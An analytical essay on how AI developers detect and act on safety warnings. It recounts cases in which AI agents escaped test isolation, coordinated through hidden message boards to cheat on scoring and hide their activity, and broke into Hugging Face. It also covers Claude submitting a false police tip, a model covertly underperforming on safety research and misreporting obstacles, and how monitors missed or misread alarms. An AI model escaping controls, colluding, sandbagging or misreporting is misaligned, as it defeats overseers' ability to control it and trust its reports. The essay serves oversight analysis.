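On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic had asked Claude to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not cover submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The website marked Claude's false tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI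 submits a false tip*.

The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Almost nine-tenths of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic is known to have noticed the tip.

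Late detection and late sharing need different remedies. Nobody can pass on a warning about something they haven't seen, so whistleblower protection wouldn't have shortened the first 72 days. Better monitoring or a rule against submitting forms would have. During the other nine days, Anthropic had information that the police lacked. Nine days seems a long time to wait before making a phone call about a murder case, but Anthropic was also stopping the test, checking other cases and informing several government agencies, and the cause of the wait isn't public.

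Other incidents show a similar difference.

| Incident | Time before the company noticed | Time from noticing to telling outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Van Rootselaar's messages, June 2025 | Days or weeks | Almost eight months |
| Anthropic: Claude breaks into an outside system, January 2026 | About seven months | Less than six weeks |
| Anthropic: Claude breaks into other outside systems, from April 2026 | About three months | About a week |
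| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | 72 days | Nine days |

The times for the break-ins are measured up to Anthropic's public reports, and the affected organisations may have heard sooner. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It published the results a week later.

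Anthropic had about 141,000 transcripts to check for that disclosure and wanted to report quickly, so it had AI agents search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found that set in August, while gathering records to share with the evaluator METR, and it led them to the January break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe. Hurrying can therefore make a company miss a danger, even when its aim is to warn people.

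### Why companies under the same pressure differ

Companies that face the same pressures behave differently in several respects, which they should not do if competition and liability determined what happened to warnings. When xAI released Grok 4 without the usual model card, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the release "utterly reckless". Anthropic told police about a tip that a spam filter had caught and that they might never have traced, even though doing so invited bad publicity. After earlier incidents, it also built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

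Most frontier developers had also avoided training methods that make a model more capable but harder to understand, although any of them could have gained an advantage by using one. Obsolete describes this restraint as a rare success of self-regulation and accuses OpenAI of ending it. Since all of these companies faced competitive pressure, that pressure alone can't explain why one used such a method and others didn't.

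Defenders of the incentive view can reply that the companies weren't under equal pressure. Obsolete links OpenAI's decision to break the taboo to its having fallen behind Anthropic, and a company in second place may feel more pressure than the leader. OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of users and has to decide what to do when some of them send violent messages, while a company with fewer consumer users faces fewer such decisions. Anthropic's disclosures were about incidents that did little harm, and it might be slower to disclose one that could bankrupt it.

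But the same commentary also blames Altman and Brockman, who stayed in charge while safety leaders came and went. Even a writer who stresses competition therefore holds leaders partly responsible. This seems right, because competition limits a company's options but its leaders still choose among them.

A better test would compare warnings by how much acting on them would burden the company. If incentives explain most failures, companies should usually pass on warnings that impose a small burden and reject those that impose a large one, whatever their culture. If culture explains more, some companies should also fail to pass on warnings that impose a small burden. The Philadelphia tip was easy to report, and Anthropic reported it within nine days of finding it. Telling police about Van Rootselaar would also have been easy, but a rule that covered everyone who wrote similar messages would have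 been much more burdensome. Outsiders would need many more cases than these two to run the test properly.

### Whether competition is an excuse

Competition can explain a company's decision without justifying it. It excuses the decision only if it leaves the company no reasonable alternative. This defence is strongest when a company decides against a long pause in training, because it could lose its lead by pausing, and if a less careful rival took over, the world might be no safer.

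The argument about speed is weak for most of the things a company could do with a warning. Telling another team about a flaw, informing the police or recording why an executive rejected a concern takes hours or days, and no rival gains much from that delay. The executives who told two OpenAI employees that tests had to move fast were also working to a launch date that OpenAI had set itself.

Leaders who think competition forces them to take risks can ask governments for rules that also bind their rivals. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a self-policing agreement with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Because the agreement has no legal force, it does little for a company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals won't.

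## The companies' case that their channels work

Frontier developers dispute that warnings get lost inside them. They say that employees have and use channels for reporting dangers, and that leaders have given up launches and training time after hearing bad news. When OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the company had dismissed their questions, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lab had internal channels for reporting safety issues, according to the Times report reprinted by DT Next.

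### The defence in the companies' own terms

Staff at these companies voice safety concerns in public. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed the Pacing the Frontier petition in July 2026 and went well beyond it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Gao comparing the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao added that people must coordinate to slow down if they want to survive. Few employers let staff talk this way about their main product. OpenAI also maintains that it fired three outspoken researchers in October 2026 for mishandling information, not for their opinions.

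The companies say confidentiality protects security as well as trade secrets. In September 2026 OpenAI was reviewing what its agents had done on other organisations' systems, where some of the agents had found weaknesses. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to be as transparent as possible but said that the affected companies should decide whether to disclose their own flaws, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Security is a good reason for silence while a flaw remains open, because publishing it would tell attackers where to look, but it is a weaker reason once the flaw is fixed.

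Altman also said that OpenAI was prioritising "as best as we can based on severity". The company does have a lot to prioritise. After the Hugging Face break-in, it kept a few services that gave its research models limited internet access, then had AI agents attack those services. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An engineer who reported a moderate flaw that month might have waited a long time for a reply and felt ignored.

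Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies more on competition for staff. When a responsible practice leads new recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by doing so, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

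### Pauses, delays and a withheld model

The companies' strongest evidence is a series of decisions that slowed their own work in the second half of 2026.

| When | Decision | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses research runs in which its models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows development of its Astra model | Early tests suggested a critical level of hacking ability |
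| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold | The break-in and the Astra tests |
| Late September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got around a block on internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic delays training its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment |

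OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". The new monitors alone use about a fifth as much computing power as the work they check. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the August decision could be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

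OpenAI's best evidence that its channels work is the model it withheld. The company had released the first version of Astra in September and planned to add its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The successor gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

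OpenAI announced the pause in GPT-6.1 Astra's release the day before its annual developer conference, where it usually shows new products. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra wasn't the model that had reached the internet eight days earlier, so OpenAI was acting on its researchers' findings before Astra had harmed anyone outside the company.

It is less clear how much this reveals about other warnings. The company had asked Jain's team to test the model, and a bad result was one of the expected outcomes. An engineer who writes to an executive about a danger nobody asked about has a harder job. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny that week, and a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging.

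Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei hasn't said whether employees asked for the delay, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose time to competitors for the sake of caution than that its reporting channels work.

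### Unflattering findings

In October and November 2026 three companies published findings that made their own models look bad.

- Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including the false tip to Philadelphia police.
- Google described, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a training mistake after which a model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them.
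- OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers.

OpenAI's finding began with complaints from its own staff. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, researchers noticed in August that Astra kept reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One of them had made no progress for days, then moved quickly after switching to another model. OpenAI built a test to check the complaint, confirmed it and published the result. A working channel should lead to this kind of investigation when staff report a problem.

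Staff first noticed the behaviour on 20 August, but OpenAI did not publish its investigation until 4 November, eleven weeks later, when customers had already been using the model for some time. Careful testing takes time, and a company that published every suspicion immediately would often be wrong. thezvi, who often criticises OpenAI, credited it in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* for sharing such reports "even when they look extremely terrible".

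All three findings are about models and how the companies trained or tested them. Admitting that a model misbehaved is embarrassing, but probably easier than admitting that a named vice-president dismissed a correct warning. Openness about models is therefore only weak evidence of openness about how managers handle warnings.

### Why a rejected warning proves little

People who review concerns can make two kinds of mistake. Psychologists who study detection call it a miss when a reviewer dismisses a real danger, a false alarm when a reviewer acts on a danger that isn't there, and a hit when a reviewer acts on a real one.

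Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees raise 200 concerns a year and five of them point to real danger. The company's reviewers correctly flag 80% of the real ones and wrongly flag 10% of the other 195:

5 × 0.8 = 4 hits

195 × 0.1 = 19.5 false alarms

Executives therefore receive about 24 alarms a year, of which only four (17%) are genuine. The reviewers are fairly good at their job, but real dangers are so rare that most of their alarms are still false. An executive who has received several false alarms could start to doubt the reviewers without being defensive.

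The reviewers also turn down about 176 concerns, including one that is real. This company would miss about one real danger a year even if every reviewer were honest, attentive and free to speak, so an unheeded warning doesn't by itself prove that a culture is bad.

### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

The reviewers could catch more of the real dangers by acting on weaker evidence, although they would also raise more false alarms. Suppose they then caught 97% of the real dangers but flagged 40% of the groundless concerns, and each false alarm cost $1 million in lost time.

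| Each year, on average | Higher bar | Lower bar |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 4 | 4.85 |
| Real dangers missed | 1 | 0.15 |
| False alarms | 19.5 | 78 |
| Total cost if a miss costs $20 million | $39.5 million | $81 million |
| Total cost if a miss costs $1 billion | $1,019.5 million | $228 million |

The lower bar for raising an alarm is worthwhile once a miss costs about 69 times as much as a false alarm. Below that ratio, it wastes money. If each miss costs $1 billion, the lower bar cuts the total cost by more than three-quarters, even though 94% of the reviewers' alarms are then false. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon would easily meet the threshold, while a bug that occasionally logs users out would not.

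This weakens the companies' defence for the most serious warnings. A company can be right that most of the concerns it rejected were groundless and still have set the bar too high, because many concerns justify spending an afternoon reading logs even though very few justify cancelling a launch.

OpenAI has accepted this reasoning for its automated monitors, whose 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. No equivalent rule is known for employees' warnings.

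Even the automated version has worked imperfectly. On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced the rule, a monitor detected that an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the alert came after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for roughly two and a half hours. OpenAI also found earlier cases in which the review process had misinterpreted real alarms. An agent had got out but failed to find the information it wanted, and the review process took that failure as a sign that it had never got out.

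### Pearl Harbor and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic argument about warnings buried among other warnings in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She studied why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States even though its codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. She called evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it "noise". She argued that American officials had plenty of signals but couldn't pick them out.

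In one intercepted message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. The request now looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships in other ports, so officials at the time could read it as ordinary, thorough spying.

Earlier false alarms also delayed the response to a real warning. On the morning of the attack, an American destroyer reported that it had fired on a submarine near the harbour entrance, more than an hour before the first bombs fell. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, waited for confirmation because he had received so many false reports of submarines. The lower bar in the invented example has the same hidden drawback, since people who receive 78 false alarms a year may stop taking new warnings seriously.

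Wohlstetter blames decision-makers less than most accounts do, but she doesn't absolve the organisation. Washington never sent Kimmel the message about the ships in the harbour, partly to keep secret that it could read the code. Some of the noise in an AI company may likewise come from its own rules about who can see what.

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, showed how knowing an outcome distorts judgement. Fischhoff gave people a short description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the 1810s and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He first told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. People who weren't told the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half.

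People judged whichever outcome Fischhoff reported to be more likely, and the facts that pointed towards it to be more relevant. When he asked other people who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, they couldn't ignore it. Likewise, a reader who learns of an employee's email after a disaster will find it hard to imagine how it looked among the other emails that arrived that week.

Companies tend to use this finding in their own defence, but it also applies to launches that turn out fine. An executive who overruled a worried engineer and then saw nothing go wrong will probably remember the worry as less reasonable than it was. The risk may have been one in ten, and the launch would still usually have gone well.

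### What the critics answer

Critics reply that OpenAI mostly slowed down after something had gone wrong. It paused research runs in July because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, although employees had complained for months about monitoring. Its September pause also followed an escape. According to Axios, Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", which suggests that earlier warnings had not been enough to make him feel the danger.

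The critics are right about those two pauses and partly right about the one in August, which OpenAI attributed to both the break-in and its test results. Their objection doesn't apply to the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra or to Anthropic's delay. Learning from an incident is better than ignoring it, but a pause isn't proof that a company listens to employees if they had asked for better safeguards before the accident and got them only afterwards.

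Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, objects that each pause is a separate decision that nobody outside the company can check. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Companies can also withdraw a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to stop training if its models became too capable for it to control. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. By November it was delaying a training run.

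techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts whether outsiders can learn much from that delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, and nobody outside will see training begin. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days before Amodei's essay, rose about 7% on the morning the news spread, though index funds were also buying them that day. Investors apparently didn't consider six weeks much of a sacrifice.

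The best evidence that the delay is real, also reported in the same newsletter, is that Anthropic had mentioned it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei has also said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a good part of its lead. That four-month delay is a bigger sacrifice than the six-week one, but Anthropic is the main source for both.

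Publication is selective as well. One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found out on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. To its credit, the company has since notified dozens of organisations about what its agents did. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a library of shared code. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach to the European Union's AI Office. The law is unclear about which incidents a company must report, so this may be lawful. Even so, outsiders see only the incidents a company chose or was obliged to disclose, and can't tell what share of the total those are.

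Rejected warnings are even harder to see, because an employee who lost an argument over a launch usually can't make that public, whereas a company can publicise a launch it delayed. Outside assessors won't entirely solve this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four assessors OpenAI has agreed to let in, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

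### The record that would prove the case

To prove its channels work, a company would have to count the warnings it rejected as well as those it acted on. It would need to log concerns that employees raised in a chat or a meeting, because a log of formal complaints would leave out most of the people who gave up early. For each concern, it would also record the decision, the reason for it, the likely harm if the concern was right, and the downsides of acting.

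The company would then have to find out which concerns were correct. Waiting for accidents isn't enough, because if it delays a launch and nothing bad happens, the delay may have prevented a disaster or been pointless. So somebody would have to test the concerns themselves, including the rejected ones, for instance by trying to break out of the environment that the engineer called insecure.

A small random sample wouldn't be enough. In the invented example, an auditor who read 20 of the 176 rejected concerns would have only an 11% chance of seeing the one that was real. It would make more sense to re-examine every rejected concern that would be catastrophic if true and sample the rest. The auditor should also check whether anyone had predicted each incident.

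A company could publish most of the results without revealing a training method or an open security flaw. It could report how many serious concerns it received, how many it acted on, how long it took, and how many of the rejected ones later proved correct. It would have to leave out details that identified the employees. A low number of concerns wouldn't count in the company's favour, just as a low number of reported drug errors didn't in the hospitals Edmondson studied.

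No frontier developer is known to have published such figures. The Hugging Face break-in is the case outsiders can examine most closely, because messages from before it are public and METR has investigated what happened.

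## What OpenAI knew before its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, its staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. This is the most detailed public case of how a frontier developer handled early warnings, so it is the best available test of the four views.

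Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day and covers what the agents did and why.

### How the agents got out

An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had given these agents ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking. It relied instead on isolation, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with each other. But they could all fetch software from one internal server, and through it they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

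Many of the agents were stuck. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, where they looked for ways to cheat. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would catch them.

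About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public uses.

### Who saw what, and when

In the table below, "no known sighting" means that OpenAI found the event in its records afterwards and nobody has said they saw it at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
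|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known sighting |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the software server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the server | No known sighting |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the test |
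| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff found that agents had taken it over |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new board | No known sighting |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off their access |
| 19 July | Took over a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests |

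According to OpenAI's report, the internal team saw some of the activity more than six weeks before the break-in. This contradicts a New York Times article, reprinted in The Indian Express, which said the agents had hacked through several systems for two months "without anyone realizing".

OpenAI gives that sighting one sentence in its technical report, without saying which team saw the messages, what the team made of them or whether it told anyone. The company was also slow to mention the sighting. After OpenAI executives described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, in early August, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut down the operation in early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI changed the date of the first sighting to late May.

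The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server as an improvised message board and as a route into the rest of the network. But they underestimated the danger and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI hasn't explained their reasoning. Perhaps hacking didn't alarm them because the agents were being tested on it, and the staff may not have known that agents had taken control of the server the day before.

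The response on 5 July was much stronger. Security staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and built a replacement without the flaw that had given the agents control. They told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Wiping the old server erased the message board as a side effect, because the leaders in charge of the response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

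OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but it used "should" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter post that most people would read. It also admitted in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

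Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched after the server was rebuilt. By late June the research model had also trained for weeks while agents could use the board, and OpenAI found that such training had rewarded some of the model's bad habits. A warning in late May would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in if it had led OpenAI to fix both the training and the server.

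### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its agents were responsible, and the next day the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Investigators found credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had collected. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering a break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

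OpenAI took eight days to notice anything after the break-in began, and two more to disclose it. Once security staff understood that the company's agents had harmed someone else, the news quickly reached executives, Hugging Face and the public. Before then, three groups of staff had each seen part of the problem, but nobody had combined what they had seen.

### The emails to executives

Two employees had apparently warned OpenAI's top executives about the underlying weakness months before the break-in. The New York Times reported on 29 September that they had emailed the executives because they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures. Two employees also told the newspaper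 that staff had raised concerns for months, including about flaws in the type of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly.

The reporters saw messages raising the employees' concerns, so the story doesn't depend only on what people remembered afterwards. But the sources were anonymous because they had no permission to discuss sensitive matters. The version that DT Next reprinted doesn't date the emails, reproduce them or name the executives who replied, and it doesn't make clear whether the reporters read the reply or only heard about it. The executives' response would be easier to excuse if the emails complained about monitoring in general than if they specifically asked for monitors on the hacking tests, since executives might have thought the company was already working on the general problem.

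OpenAI's published response, that it takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, doesn't address the emails directly.

OpenAI's findings support the employees' main point, that the monitoring gap was in testing. Before the break-in, the company had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it had none on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

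The reason the executives reportedly gave fits this case less well, because the research model behind most of the attack had no release date to meet. A launch schedule could still have mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol went through the same test, but nobody has publicly connected the emails to that test.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters on 4 September that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The agents used the edits to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI acknowledged the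 next day that its agents had used wikis as message boards.

According to Willison's timeline, the agents began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June. On 21 June, a person or program had visited the site from internet addresses belonging to OpenAI, according to tbreak's *OpenAI agents German wiki message board*. A last burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

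The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at the company knew 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face that agents were coordinating on the open internet. That would have been six days before on-call staff decided that a similar message board was no reason to stop a test.

The timing makes this plausible, but a visit from a company's address doesn't identify the visitor or show what they understood. The visitor could have been an automated program, or a researcher following an odd link in a log. The training run could have ended on schedule the next day, or someone may have stopped it because the agents were wasting computing power, and thought no more about it. Even an employee who understood what was happening may not have told the security staff.

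The evidence about what OpenAI's officials knew later is better. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the episode weeks before the September article and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. They probably learned of it after the break-in, too late to use it to prevent the attack. OpenAI didn't immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to the agency's *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

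Four people also told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at what the agents had done but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, but the Reuters article she was summarising doesn't contain that claim.

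Nolan also reports that the European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when. The date would help establish how long officials had known.

### Other signs

OpenAI could have learned from a published report that agents might behave this way. METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). It published the report on 19 May, a week before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the server.

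A count like this is a warning about agents in general. It could have given OpenAI a reason to monitor its hacking tests more closely, but on-call staff couldn't have learned from it that the agents on their screens were about to attack another company. OpenAI also had an example from its own work. It wrote in a July post that it had paused internal access to a long-running model, so some of its staff already thought that such a model could need tighter limits. There is no public evidence that those staff had heard about the message board, or that the on-call staff had heard about the pause.

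Some signs went unnoticed altogether. In September a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity in August, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than that. "Imagine if they caught this behaviour in May," Wiedermann-Moeller said in Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

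Two people familiar with the matter told the same agency that OpenAI staff hadn't realised their agents were behind the malicious activity on RubyGems until outsiders found it. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen these signs, so culture can't directly explain why nobody passed them on, but it might help explain why the company wasn't looking for them.

### What METR could not examine

OpenAI invited METR in while its own investigation was under way, and the two reached an agreement on 29 July, eight days after the public disclosure. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice to fill gaps in the data, so they stayed six in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and they interviewed nine of its researchers. METR praised OpenAI's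 staff as forthcoming.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could study. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. They agreed on seven questions, all of them about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope.

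METR therefore couldn't check what the internal team saw in May, and it didn't ask why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. It also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Nearly everything the public knows about which employees saw what comes from OpenAI or from anonymous sources.

Several OpenAI researchers told METR in interviews that these models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. METR put this in a footnote and didn't report when the researchers had found out. They could have known in May or learned it from the logs after the break-in.

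The dates also excluded 19 July, when agents took over a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model involved came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought this takeover probably mattered more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was.

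OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also says that trying not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

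Some of the limits came from the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it tended to accept the rogue agents' reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, said they learned some of the most important facts only on their last day. More time would probably have produced a better report, even within the limits OpenAI set.

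### How the four views fare

The view that employees stay silent fits this case worst. Two employees wrote to executives, and others reportedly complained for months. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter after the October firings, that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They may have remembered the earlier culture too fondly because they wanted to show how much the firings had changed, but they had no reason to flatter the company that had just dismissed them.

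Silence could still explain why the leaders handling the server failure hadn't heard of the message board nearly six weeks after a team saw it in late May. Members of that team may have thought it wasn't their place to raise it, as many of the employees Detert and Edmondson interviewed thought about other problems. They may instead have thought the board was harmless, or reported it to somebody who did nothing. A report or chat message from that week would probably show which of these happened, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

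If the Times account is accurate, the emails are good evidence that leaders resist challenge. The employees asked whether monitoring was adequate, and the executives answered with a schedule. The repair on 5 July also looks like what Argyris called single-loop learning, because OpenAI fixed the flaw and restarted the tests two days later without finding out why its agents had been working together. But the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board, so ignorance explains the failure to investigate as well as defensiveness does. And on-call staff made the decision to continue on 27 June, with no sign that an executive had overruled anyone.

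The push for speed explains the executives' reported reply and perhaps the quick restart. It may also help explain the missing monitors, which use a lot of computing power. It is a weaker explanation for why, for eight days, the on-call staff's discovery did not reach the leaders who needed it, since passing it on would have taken one message and delayed nothing. Secrecy between teams could have blocked that message, but nobody has reported a rule that did. The alleged resistance from legal advisers concerns the investigation afterwards, so fear of liability does not explain anything that happened before the break-in.

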